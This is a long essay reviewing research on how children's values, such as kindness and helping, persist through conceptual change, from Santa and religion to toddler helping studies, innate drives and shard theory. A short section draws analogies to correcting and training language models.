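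Soon after children find out the truth about Santa, they start helping to keep it from younger children. UT News' *Is Believing in Santa Bad or Good for Kids* (2020) advises parents to give a child who has found out an adult role in keeping the myth alive for younger siblings. One child in the study by Mills and colleagues was proud to know what the younger ones didn't, and said, "I was trusted enough to keep a secret." Enjoying this new role may have made the child mind losing Santa less.

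Parents are also successors of a sort to Santa. A boy who loved whoever brought the presents can transfer his gratitude to his parents, but if he loved an old man with flying reindeer, or the thought that such things could happen, nothing replaces what he loved. One child told the researchers of feeling devastated that "there really was no magic anywhere". As with weight and density, the boy's old feeling may not determine which of these he loved, since until then the presents and the magic had always come together.

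Researchers asked 440 British parents how their children, aged four to nine, behaved in November and again in the week before Christmas. The children's behaviour improved slightly, but belief in Santa alone did not predict good behaviour, even though parents tell children that Santa rewards it. The improvement was associated mainly with how much the family took part in Christmas rituals, which can continue after a child stops believing. If this is right, a girl who shares her chocolate with her brother at six, and still does at nine when she no longer believes, is not an example of a value surviving the loss of a belief, because her sharing didn't depend on Santa.

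### Imaginary friends and dead relatives

A child can also be attached to somebody she has never believed in. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor, who has interviewed many children about their imaginary companions, found that they mostly know the companion is pretend. A girl may keep a place at the table for an invisible friend and get cross when her father sits on him, but still tell a visitor that he isn't real. Yoo and colleagues included imaginary friends in their list of fantasy beliefs, but the parents they interviewed named these friends less often than any other figure, both for their children and for themselves.

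If a child's love for Santa is partly like her love for an imaginary friend, it could survive the discovery that he isn't real without any adjustment, just as people stay fond of characters in novels. Its survival would reveal little about ontological crises, because the feeling was for a character in a story from the start and didn't depend on believing he was real.

Unlike Santa, dead relatives once existed. Children, like the adults mentioned earlier, often hold two accounts of death at once. A boy may say that his grandfather's body has stopped working and that his grandfather can see him from heaven. He learns both from adults because, as Yoo and colleagues point out, children cannot observe what happens after death and have to rely on what people tell them. He can therefore love both the man he remembers and the man he believes is in heaven. If he later stops believing in heaven, he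 still has memories of his grandfather, whereas a child who stops believing in Santa has only memories of things her parents did.

### People who leave religion

The NZ Herald quotes researchers who call Santa "akin to a god" and think that studying him could help explain how religion develops. But the comparison has limits, and in a humorous Carleton University piece written in his voice, Santa concedes that he has failed to attract "a substantial community of true believers". Adults also expect children to stop believing in Santa and welcome them into the secret, whereas somebody who stops believing in God may lose friends, weekly habits and an explanation of why they should be good. Some children connect the two themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Telling the truth about Santa Claus* describes a girl who learned the truth on the way to Sunday school and asked on the way home whether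 God was real.

Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues have studied whether people who leave religion keep some of its values. They call what remains "religious residue". *Religious residue* (2021) reports three studies. *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes them in more detail. The first study included 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of them formerly religious. Religious people scored highest on measures such as how helpful they considered themselves, people who had never been religious scored lowest, and formerly religious people scored in between.

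The second study measured the behavior of 1,626 people. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Religious people gave the most, former believers less, and those who had never believed the least. Participants could also offer five to fifteen more minutes for another survey. Religious people offered more time than either of the other groups, and former believers did not stand out. Young also points out that the researchers asked everybody about religion first, which may have reminded believers and former believers how they ought to behave. Van Tongeren replies that this is unlikely to matter because participants answered many different questions.

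The third study used a yearly survey of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017, with 31,604 participants. Volunteers who lost their religion were much more likely to continue volunteering than to stop. Because the same people answered each year, the study didn't rely on memory, which makes it better evidence than anything on Santa. But it isn't clear that religion had a lasting effect. If nine in ten volunteers continue from one year to the next whatever they believe, most of those who lose their faith will continue too. Young notes that many people with no religion volunteer, and that being a volunteer may be part of how they see themselves.

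People who eventually leave a religion may have been less devout than those who stay, and so may have held its values less strongly all along. That would be a simpler explanation for averages that fall in the middle. Not everyone who leaves stops believing, either. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* quotes Van Tongeren on evangelicals who gave up the name after the 2016 American election but may still have believed in God. If they did, giving up the name removed nothing from their view of what exists. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines the negative religious beliefs that linger in people who have left.

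If Wei Dai is right, a person who stops believing in God should keep the values that concern other people, because other people still exist. Two later projects bear on this, and two of the researchers describe them in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are 'done'*. The first, *Religious Identity and Morality*, looked at care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in samples of 312 and 957. It reports that support for these moral concerns was again highest among believers, lower among former believers and lowest among people who never believed. According to The Conversation, the exception was fairness, which former believers supported about as much as believers did.

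The second project questioned the same young Americans from adolescence to their middle or late twenties. Those who had left religion cared more about security, conformity and tradition than those who had never been religious, but less than those who had stayed. Benevolence, the value closest to a child's care for others, did not differ statistically significantly between those who had left and those who had never been religious. Most people's kindness probably owes little to religion, so leaving would change it little, which would fit Wei Dai's view. But those who left may instead have lost some kindness that religion had given them, or the study may have missed a small difference.

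Former believers' lasting concern for tradition and conformity is harder for Wei Dai to explain, and so is the way it changes over time. The Conversation reports that the longer people have been out of religion, the more their morals and values resemble those of people who never had one. In de Blanc's terms, removing God from the model leaves the old goal unchanged on every remaining state and gives no reason for the goal to drift. Wei Dai's argument shows that a former believer can still make sense of her old values, but whether she keeps them may depend on things his list of categories leaves out, such as whom she sees on Sundays and what they expect of her.

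## Comparisons of upbringing and the role of adult correction

Someone who leaves a religion also leaves people who expected certain things of her, whereas a child has such people around her nearly all the time. Her parents already think of the dog as an animal, count exactly and excuse accidents. While she learns to do the same, they keep telling her to be gentle, to share and to say sorry. Her values may survive each change in her concepts only because adults keep teaching them to her, in which case she would be relearning them without a visible gap.

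Scaffolding is psychologists' term for the teaching, prompting and correction that adults use to help a child do what she can't yet do alone. They have mostly studied it in toddlers who help with small tasks, because helping starts early and is easy to film. These toddlers are younger than the children who go through most of the conceptual changes described so far, so the research is better evidence about how a value begins than about how it survives a conceptual change.

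### Requests and praise at home

Dahl (2015), in *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples*, interviewed 76 mothers and filmed 51 middle-class American families at home. The infants were 11 to 25 months old. Most helped from about their first birthday, and their families often encouraged, thanked or praised them.

In *The Context of Early Helping Behavior*, an early report on the same project by Dahl, Schuck and colleagues, mothers described a recent occasion on which their child had helped. Somebody had asked for the help in 35 per cent of cases, and the child got some form of praise in 66 per cent. In the first 12 families filmed, the shares were 51 and 63 per cent. Mothers praised older children less, perhaps because they had come to expect the help. Parents were more likely to correct or add to what the child had done at 24 months than at 14 months. In *Happily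 Unhelpful*, a survey of more than 500 families, the mother of a 23-month-old said of his help, "it is usually unhelpful, but I praise him for helping anyway while correcting".

So correction is common enough to play the role the explanation gives it. Its effect seems to depend on age. In the 12 filmed families, children whose parents praised them more helped more at 14 months but less at 24 months, although this reversal fell just short of statistical significance. *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK*, by Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues, reviews larger studies of Western families, which follow the same pattern. Encouragement at 13 to 15 months is linked to more helping a few months later, but in older children praise and rewards tend to be linked to less. In an experiment by Dahl, described in Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)*,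 encouragement made a difference to younger infants but not to those between 15 and 18 months, who may already have been skilled helpers.

If children helped only because adults kept prompting them, encouragement should still matter at 18 months. The negative link at older ages is harder to interpret, since parents may praise and prompt a child more because she helps less. For example, a project summary published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, reports that mothers who gave their toddlers more opportunities to help had toddlers who helped less. The researchers suspect that the mothers were compensating.

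### Mothers who insist and mothers who explain

Comparing societies covers a wider range of upbringing than studying one town. Köster, Cavalcante and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Influences on Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, studied children aged 18 to 30 months in a German city, a Brazilian city and rural Brazil. Each mother asked her child to help clear things up. Mothers in rural Brazil were serious and insistent, while the German mothers asked politely, pleaded and explained why they needed help. Mothers in the Brazilian city did some of both.

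At all three sites, children of more insistent mothers were more likely to do as their mothers asked. The researchers also checked whether a child would hand a dropped object back to a stranger without being asked. Mothers' insistence predicted this kind of helping only in rural Brazil, and mothers' explaining predicted it only in Germany. Children seemed to learn to help in whatever way their society teaches it.

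Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) did not find this in a larger study, *Helping Infants to Help*, of 273 infants and their mothers in a Ugandan farming district, a Ugandan city and the north of England. At 16 months, the mother and child sat on a mat with a cup, toy shovel and sieve in the corners. The mother had three minutes to get the child to put them in a box without touching anything herself, and observers rated from 0 to 3 how insistent she was and how much she asked and explained. At 16 and 22 months, an experimenter stacked cups and drank from a bottle, repeatedly dropping things and reaching for them. She never thanked a child who handed one back.

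Mothers' insistence predicted both kinds of helping at all three sites. With each extra point on the insistence scale, the estimated odds that a child put an object in the box were about 2.3 times as high, and the odds that the child handed one back to the experimenter were about 1.5 times as high. The link with unprompted helping was about as strong at 22 months as at 16. Almost all the English mothers asked and explained, but the children of those who did so more were not more helpful. A separate study by Köster's group, *Culture-Specific Socialization in the First Year Predicts Infants' Prosocial Development*, found that mothers' insistence at 10 months predicted helping at 24 months.

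The mothers were probably not just reacting to their children in the session. A child who dawdles gives her mother more reason to repeat herself, which would link insistence with less helping, not more. But insistent mothers may give their children more chores, or pass on a temperament that makes them eager to join in.

Differences between the sites don't follow the same rule.

| | Rural Uganda | Urban Uganda | England |
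|---|---|---|---|
| How insistent mothers were | Most | In between | Least |
| Helping when the mother asked | Less | Less | Most |
| Helping the experimenter unasked | Most | Less | Less |

English infants had the least insistent mothers and were by far the most likely to put the objects in the box. They may have been more used to games in which an adult asks for a toy. Vreden and colleagues write in their summary that unprompted helping was higher in Uganda than in Britain, but this was true only of the farming district. Urban Ugandan mothers were also more insistent than English ones, yet their infants did not differ from the English infants in unprompted helping.

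Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues also compared 39 farming families from the same part of Uganda with 43 British families from in and around York. The British mothers reported using more ways to encourage helping, and British infants whose mothers used more of them helped more at 18 months. There was no such link in Uganda, yet the Ugandan infants were more likely to help than the British ones. How much a Ugandan mother had valued goals such as obedience and harmony when her child was 11 months old did predict helping. More than 85 per cent of the Ugandan mothers expected their 18-month-olds to help, against 35 per cent of the British mothers.

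The anthropologist David Lancy has suggested a reason for this. In some societies adults think that children have to learn to be helpful, so they teach and praise. In others adults assume that small children want to join in, expect them to, and put up with the mess. A child in the second kind of family gets few lessons but sees a lot of helping. Seeing it probably has some effect, since 16-month-olds in an experiment reported by the Society for Research in Child Development (2018) helped more after watching other people help.

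Adults therefore influence how much toddlers help, but no single teaching method is necessary. Kärtner (2018), in *Beyond dichotomies*, describes early kindness as a product of both children's own inclinations and what adults do with them. Kind acts also don't all vary in the same way. Buryn-Weitzel reports in her thesis that British and Ugandan infants were equally likely to share a toy with an adult.

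### Rewards, orders and empty rooms

Adults can also reward children for being good. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tested how this affects helping. An experimenter at a desk dropped pens, paper balls and clips and reached for them in vain. For a third of the children, she held out a toy cube as she reached and said, "For this, you get a cube." The cubes worked a machine that jingled. She thanked and praised another third for helping, and silently took the object from the rest.

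Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter went on dropping things but stopped giving rewards or praise. A musical toy was now in the opposite corner, and the child had to leave it to help. Children who had earned cubes helped on 53 per cent of the nine trials, those who had been praised on 81 per cent, and those who had received nothing on 89 per cent. The difference between praise and nothing was not statistically significant.

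Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers want to help for its own sake, and that a reward can replace this wish with a wish for the reward, so that a girl who gets a cube each time comes to see helping as a way to get cubes. With only 12 children in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also left out 18 children who wouldn't leave their parents or helped fewer than five times, so its results apply only to toddlers who were already keen to help. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might do some good for children with little inclination to help.

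Other experiments have had mixed results. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites one in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get a prize for it. The paper attributes the conflict to timing, since a promised prize encourages helping, while an unexpected one afterwards makes the child think that she helped for the prize. But the toddlers saw the cube before they helped. A more likely explanation is that the preschoolers could still win the prize when the experimenters measured their helping, while the toddlers no longer could. A 1989 study of school-age children by Richard Fabes and colleagues found that rewards increased helping at the time but reduced it later, most of all in children whose mothers said they relied on rewards. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) found that rewards also reduced later sharing in three-year-olds.

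The effect may not hold everywhere. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues cite a study in which German mothers who used material rewards had less helpful toddlers, but mothers in Delhi who used them did not.

In a later experiment, *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, Warneken and Tomasello (2013) varied what the parents of two-year-olds did while a stranger dropped things. Some parents encouraged their child to help, some sat and watched, and some waited outside. In a second version, an adult ordered the child to help, drew attention to the problem, or left the room. The children helped about equally often in all these conditions. They also did so afterwards, when no parent was present and they could sit in a tractor or play in a pool of balls instead.

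This is evidence against the idea that toddlers help only under supervision, but it doesn't show that they would have become helpful without adults, because every child had already spent two years at home. Each group in the main experiment again had only 12 children, too few to detect a moderate difference.

Trained sharing seems more fragile. Warneken and Tomasello describe a 1979 experiment in which an adult taught four- and five-year-olds to share with other children and praised them when they did. The children then shared more during free play when the trainer was in the room, but no more than before the training when she was away. In a 1980 experiment, praise made five- and seven-year-olds give more right away, but not on a different task or a later occasion. Praise had a lasting effect only among eight- to ten-year-olds, and only when it described the child as a helpful person instead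 of describing the act.

If a value needs adult correction to last, children should stop acting on it when the adults go away. Children kept helping a stranger pick up a pen but stopped sharing, at least in the way the trainer had taught. This may be because handing over a pen takes only a few seconds, while sharing leaves a child with less for herself. The children at the Boston museum kept most of their stickers even though they said they ought to share equally. Correction may therefore matter more for fairness than for helping.

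### From joining in to caring

A value that a toddler learned from her mother could later persist without her help, so we can't infer what happens in the fifth year from the effects of scaffolding in the second. The toddler and the five-year-old also may not have the same value. In *From Interest to Obligation*, Dahl and Paulus point out that one-year-olds often play instead of helping, treat helping as something of a game, and don't seem to feel that they have to do it. *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* proposes that infants first join in what other people are doing, without meaning to benefit anybody, and come to act for another person's sake during the second year.

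An experiment in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* supports the idea that the change is gradual. Preschoolers gave more help to people who needed it than to people who didn't, but one-and-a-half-year-olds did not. The paper also cites research in which toddlers helped much less if the experimenter had not first played with them by passing objects back and forth.

On this view, a boy who hands his mother the pegs at 15 months enjoys handing things over, and at five he carries a bag because she looks tired. She calls both acts helping and may say that he has always been a helpful child. This would be retrospective labelling if he acquired the concern for her later, or heterotypic continuity if a wish to please her lies behind both acts. Adults could be important in either case, because they respond to his game with the pegs as if it were kindness, and he may come to see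 it that way too. *Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior*, a study of 325 toddlers, suggests that taking part in such acts at home may even help children understand what other people need.

*Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) covers the next years, when children rebuild their ideas of minds, life and number. The researchers tested 336 children aged four to nine in six societies, in pairs of the same age. One child watched from a few metres away while the other played a marble game in which two things went wrong. A container broke and spilled its marbles, which the player could easily pick up alone, and the player could not open a box that the watching child knew how to open. The table gives the estimated probability that the watching child helped, averaged over the ages.

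| Society | Marbles spilled | Box would not open |
|---|---|---|
| ≠Akhoe Hai//om, foragers in Namibia | 70% | 85% |
| Germans in a town | 62% | 85% |
| Kikuyu, farmers in Kenya | 45% | 75% |
| Quechua, farmers in Bolivia | 76% | 88% |
| Samburu, herders in Kenya | 61% | 81% |
| Wichí, foragers in Argentina | 67% | 84% |

German children are rarely without an adult, while children in the other societies regularly spend time with other children and no adults. Farming and herding families need their children's work, but German and forager children have few duties. None of these differences in upbringing matches the differences in how much the children helped. The two farming societies are at opposite ends of the table, and the closely supervised Germans are in the middle.

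When the box stuck, nine-year-olds in every society were about as likely to help as four-year-olds. When the marbles spilled, the oldest children were 20 to 27 percentage points less likely to help than the youngest. Together, these results suggest that older children are better at seeing who needs help, rather than less helpful, as the marbles alone would suggest. Older children also more often explained how the box worked instead of only opening it. German children were much more likely than any others to explain and open it at the same time, which fits the way German parents talk children through a task.

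Children's willingness to help another child in real difficulty therefore stays level through these years, despite very different amounts of adult supervision. This fits either persistence or re-derivation from an innate drive, and counts against the view that close adult supervision sustains the value. It doesn't rule out relearning, because adults in all six societies want children to help one another, all the children in the study were enrolled at school, and children without adults around still correct each other. As with the boat experiments, each child took part at only one age, and nobody tested which concepts the children had.

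Zeidler and colleagues expected more differences to appear with age. They cite earlier research in which young children in different societies were similarly kind, while older children diverged as they adjusted to local expectations, especially when kindness required a sacrifice. If that is right, children continue to help in ways that require little of them wherever they grow up, but learn from the adults around them how much to give away. Relearning, or at least continued learning, would then explain norms of sharing better than it explains helping.

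None of these studies recorded what adults told a child while one of her concepts was changing. A theory-of-mind study could do this by recording families at home in the months before and after a child first passes the Maxi false-belief task. If correction preserves children's kindness, it should matter most in those months, and children whose parents say little about other people's feelings then should be more likely to have lapses in kindness.

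Parents who correct a child also comfort her, play with her and talk to her. Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues list warmth, responsiveness and secure attachment among the things psychologists have linked with kindness in children. A trial that randomly assigned neglected children to good foster parents would change all of these along with correction. If the fostered children became more concerned for others, the trial could show that care matters for that concern, but it would not show that correction had preserved a value when the children's concepts changed.

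### Raising children and correcting machines

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science, that parents have always faced the alignment problem. Her reason is that they raise autonomous, intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Carers pass on what earlier generations valued, and they also give children a protected place to experiment and work out new goals for new circumstances. She thinks that anyone who builds truly autonomous machines will have to care for them in this way and help them create their own goals.

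Gopnik's comparison is less reassuring than it first seems for someone who wants a machine to keep the values it was given, because in her account a good upbringing neither preserves values exactly nor is meant to. The children who became vegetarians in meat-eating families, for example, acted on their concern for animals in a way their parents had not. Gopnik says that the goals of each new generation have by and large served the human community, "at least, so far". She offers no evidence for this, and many of the reasons it might be true may not apply to machines. One such reason is that no child is much more powerful than all the adults around her. The column also doesn't discuss what happens to a goal when the concepts in it change.

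Language models also receive a great deal of correction, but mostly from developers in post-training, after the models have already formed many concepts. A child hears "gently!" while she is still working out what a dog is. During pretraining, nobody watches the model form a concept and tells it how to treat the things it applies to. The training text contains both advice about dogs and cruelty to dogs, and the model learns to predict both.

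Scoring a model's answers in post-training resembles giving a toddler cubes for helping, but the mechanisms differ. The toddler saw the cube, wanted it and probably drew a conclusion about why she was helping, whereas a score changes the model whether or not the model represents the score. The experiments with rewards therefore don't establish that scoring will undermine a model's good tendencies. They do suggest testing a model by measuring its conduct when nothing indicates that anyone is scoring it, as Warneken and Tomasello measured helping after the cubes had stopped.

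After release, correction becomes more superficial, because developers usually leave a model's weights fixed until the next version. A user who tells the model that it was unkind may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same place unless the product saves a note. Developers also use standing instructions and filters that block some answers, which control what the model does without changing its weights, like the trainer whose pupils shared only while she was in the room. Developers can use the failures they find to train the next version. This is closer to what parents do, though it happens in large steps rather than many times a day.

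Adults who correct a child also have the advantage of already knowing the concepts she is moving towards. A father can tell his daughter that the dog can't understand her but can still be hurt, because he knows how people who think of dogs as animals treat them. Developers are in the same position as long as a model is learning concepts that people already have. If a model came to describe the world in terms that no person understood, its developers could still object to what it did, but they could not tell it what kindness requires in those terms.

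## Studies of infants, twins and brain injury, and the role of innate drives

Correction from adults is only one of the things that guide a child. Without being taught, she also gets hungry, flinches at loud noises and likes being held. If part of her concern for others comes from innate drives like these, she could re-derive that concern under each new concept, without adults teaching it again and without the old value having lasted.

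Psychologists have looked for innate social drives in babies, twins and people who suffered brain injuries in infancy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a detailed account of how such drives could produce values.

### From crude cues to learned concepts

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, learns from scratch, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its connections start with random strengths, so its first outputs are useless, and experience gradually improves them. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering system, whose circuits come largely from the genes. Some of these circuits run simple reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold,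 and others send reward signals to the learning system. Byrnes thinks that people and squirrels have roughly similar learning systems, but that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because their steering systems reward different things.

The steering system contains none of the concepts that people think with. Byrnes explains why with the example of a mouse, which runs from a dark shape expanding in the upper part of its view, since the shape is often a bird. Genes could not connect this reaction to the mouse's visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and genes don't determine which cells will represent a bird. The steering system therefore needs its own crude detectors, such as the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that responds to movement, faces and threats.

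A crude detector can recognize a face but not a colleague. An essay in Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone whose work he admires. The shame seems to involve an innate penalty, although no innate circuit could represent admired scientists. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering system, such as the one that produces tears. It starts with inputs from many neurons and keeps only those that improve its predictions. Once it has learned, a thought can trigger the innate response without any crude cue.

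Laughter shows how far learning can extend an innate drive. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit makes babies laugh at a slight danger when they are otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. What he calls the Thought Assessor for laughter learns which situations go with that response. As the child's concepts become more abstract, so do the situations, and eventually she laughs at an awkward remark.

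The same process could explain why the girl who loved her dog at four still loves it at ten. At four, the dog's warmth, eyes and whimpering set off an innate response, and a Thought Assessor connects that response with the neurons that represent the dog as a person who barks. By ten, different neurons represent the dog as an animal with a heart and lungs. The dog still leans against her and whimpers, so the Thought Assessor learns to use the new neurons, and only the innate drive has to stay the same. The 2012 commenter on babies and object permanence also relied on unchanging reward circuitry, but did not explain how it could respond to later concepts.

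Byrnes's model does allow for some persistence. In a 2025 essay on why people care about others they can't see, he suggests that the brain's detector for other people learns only when a crude cue is present, such as a face or a voice. Without such a cue, it still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't learn, so most of us don't gradually learn to cheat our absent friends. He explains phobias in a similar way. If the thought of a spider is enough to produce fear, the fear seems to confirm itself each time, and encounters with thousands of harmless spiders may not remove it.

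On this account, when a child learns new biology, her feelings for the family dog should adjust more easily than her feelings for whales, if she has never met one. She has no crude cues from whales to rebuild the feeling from, so it would have to persist or fade. None of the studies of animals described earlier made this comparison.

Most of the evidence for the model concerns its individual parts. The Asterisk essay describes a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if genes specify those regions in more detail. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the mouse to seek company. But according to the essay, the theory is far from validated in its details, and the experiments it describes did not track whether a value survived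 a change in concepts.

### Babies and helpful puppets

Innate social drives should appear early in life. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn reported that babies prefer those who help others. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the experiment. Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When allowed to reach for one of the two characters, the infants tended to choose the helper.

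Other researchers objected that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and that infants may simply like whichever character appears alongside the bouncing. Hamlin then tested this by varying whether the climber bounced and whether it looked towards the top of the hill. She concluded that infants' preference for the helper depended on seeing the climber look towards its goal.

Later attempts to repeat the original result have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The ManyBabies consortium, which also ran the study of the bear and the mouse, then tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old at 37 laboratories on five continents, and reported the results in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. Of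 the 567 infants included in the analysis, 49 per cent preferred the helper, about what one would expect by chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later or does not exist.

Some positive results remain. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference for helpers using a story about a ball, and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. It suggests that either difference might explain why this study succeeded where others had failed. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of the consortium's work, cautions that current methods with infants have limitations that larger samples can't overcome. The failed replications therefore don't prove that babies are indifferent to helpers, but the hill experiment no longer gives much reason to think babies are born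 preferring helpers.

Byrnes's model doesn't depend on this result, because it requires only that some crude cues from other people trigger innate responses. A child could have such responses for years before she judges how one puppet treats another.

### Concern in the first year

Crying is a better candidate for an innate response. According to *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, a review of research on empathy, newborns cry when they hear another baby cry, even at one or two days old, when they have had little time to learn to do so. But a baby who cries at the sound may only be upset, and researchers disagree about when concern for the other person begins.

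The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that concern for others begins in the second year. On his account, a baby can share someone's distress but can't be concerned about that person until she knows explicitly that the two of them are separate people. Psychologists often test for this knowledge by checking whether children recognise themselves in a mirror, which they do at around 18 months. If Hoffman is right, concern for others depends on a new concept, so it can't have existed before children acquired that concept and survived the change.

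Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, tested this by visiting 165 Israeli infants at home at three, six, 12 and 18 months old; 147 remained at the last visit. During each visit, an experimenter pretended for a minute to have hurt her knee, the infant's mother pretended to have hurt her finger on a toy, and the infant watched a video of another baby crying. Observers rated the infant's concern from 0 to 3, looking for a serious or sad expression directed at the person in distress, along with sympathetic sounds or leaning towards her. They separately rated whether the infant became upset and whether the infant tried to help.

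Some infants already showed concern for others at three months. Those who showed more than their peers tended to do so at later visits too, and those who showed more at three to six months tried harder to help at 18 months. Average concern rose only modestly with age and levelled off in the second year, while attempts to help increased rapidly. Davidov and colleagues conclude that babies can feel concern before they have explicit knowledge of themselves, and that they need only a basic sense of the difference between themselves and others.

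Unlike most of the earlier studies, this one observed the same children before and after the age at which a concept usually appears. If Davidov and colleagues are right about the early signs, a child's concern for others can continue while she acquires the concept of herself as a person. However, a three-month-old with a serious face may be paying attention to an unusual noise rather than caring about the person who makes it. The researchers included neutral scenes with the mother and another baby for comparison, but none with the experimenter. Some babies may also be more attentive than others at every age, which would make their scores consistent even if they weren't concerned about anyone.

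*Developmental psychology* (2024), LMU Munich's summary of its own longitudinal study, puts the first signs of concern later, at 18 months. Markus Paulus, a psychologist there, says that a child must be able to tell herself from the other person to feel concern. Both groups may accept that babies respond to distress long before that, and disagree about when the response counts as concern. The innate drive could be the response to a cry, and the girl could build her later concern for her crying brother from it as she learns what a person is.

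### Twins and callous children

Byrnes thinks that social drives are separate from intelligence, because some sociopaths understand the world and themselves very well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in children, which they call callous-unemotional traits. These children feel little guilt and are not much affected when others are hurt.

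In 2005, Essi Viding and her colleagues studied callous-unemotional traits in seven-year-old British twins, using teachers' ratings. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, genes probably account for some of the differences between children. They found that genes strongly influenced whether a child had very high levels of these traits. Among badly behaved children with such traits, genes also strongly influenced the bad behaviour, and the twins' shared family had no detectable effect. Among badly behaved children without the traits, genes mattered less and the shared family mattered more.

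This fits re-derivation. Twins usually hear the same lessons about kindness, so if one is much more callous than the other, the lessons alone can't explain the difference. The earlier comparison of four explanations included the prediction that a value that depends on an innate drive will come back mostly in children with a strong drive.

Twin studies can detect only what makes children differ. If nearly every family teaches its children not to hurt people, that teaching produces few differences between them, and a twin study will show little effect from it even if no child would be kind without it. Twin studies also can't show where in the brain genes have their effect. The genes might weaken a drive in the steering system or make a child slower to learn from other people's distress.

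### Injuries to the prefrontal cortex

In 1999, Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable families and had normal general intelligence. Yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse, and neither punishment nor treatment had helped. They reasoned about moral dilemmas like children at the first of Kohlberg's stages, thinking mostly about avoiding punishment and getting what they wanted. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but most can still reason normally about such dilemmas.

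In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues compared a small group of people who had suffered damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex early in life with people who had suffered similar damage as adults. The early-damage group was more willing than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody for personal gain. Those injured as adults rejected such acts about as firmly as healthy people did.

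These cases test Byrnes's model only indirectly, because he puts the cortex in the learning system. The patients presumably had intact steering systems, so they should have had the usual drives. According to the model, they would still fail to develop normal concern if the damage stopped those drives from attaching to concepts. But the injuries would have the same effect if children acquire their values mainly from adults, since a child with a damaged learning system would also learn less from correction. The two patients from stable homes do show that a good upbringing isn't always enough for a child to develop normal concern.

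The difference between early and late injuries is more informative. People who lost the brain region as adults kept the moral judgments they had already formed. If the region were needed to rebuild moral values continually, they should have gradually lost those values. This is some evidence that values persist, at least in adults, whose concepts are no longer changing much. The evidence is limited because participants were judging stories, and someone can remember that it is wrong to hurt people for money and still care less about people than before.

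A direct test would need children who had lost a social drive early in life but could learn normally. Damage to the hypothalamus or brainstem would rarely have such a narrow effect, since these regions also control hunger, body temperature and breathing.

### Shard theory and heritable values

Alex Turner, who disagreed with Armstrong about whether people rename their values, developed a rival account with Quintin Pope in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely when the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner call this influence on decisions a shard, and think a person's values consist of many shards.

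Pope and Turner agree with Byrnes that most of the brain learns from scratch and that genes can't refer directly to learned concepts. People fear death, for example, but genes can't specify which neurons will represent it. The three disagree mainly about how much is innate. Pope and Turner think a few crude rewards are enough, because learning does the rest. Byrnes thinks there are many specific social drives, which keep correcting what a person has learned.

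In Byrnes's model, the dog's warmth and whimpering keep setting off the girl's innate drives, which rebuild her attachment to the dog when her concept of it changes. In shard theory, the rewards she had at four have already built an attachment, which goes on influencing what she does whenever the dog is around. It could persist without new rewards, provided that her new way of thinking about the dog still activates it. Seeing what happens when the rewards stop would therefore be a good test. Byrnes expects most learned desires to fade, just as a mouse loses interest in a smell it associates with cheese if the cheese stops coming. He treats phobias as exceptions. If values are shards, one might expect them to last longer.

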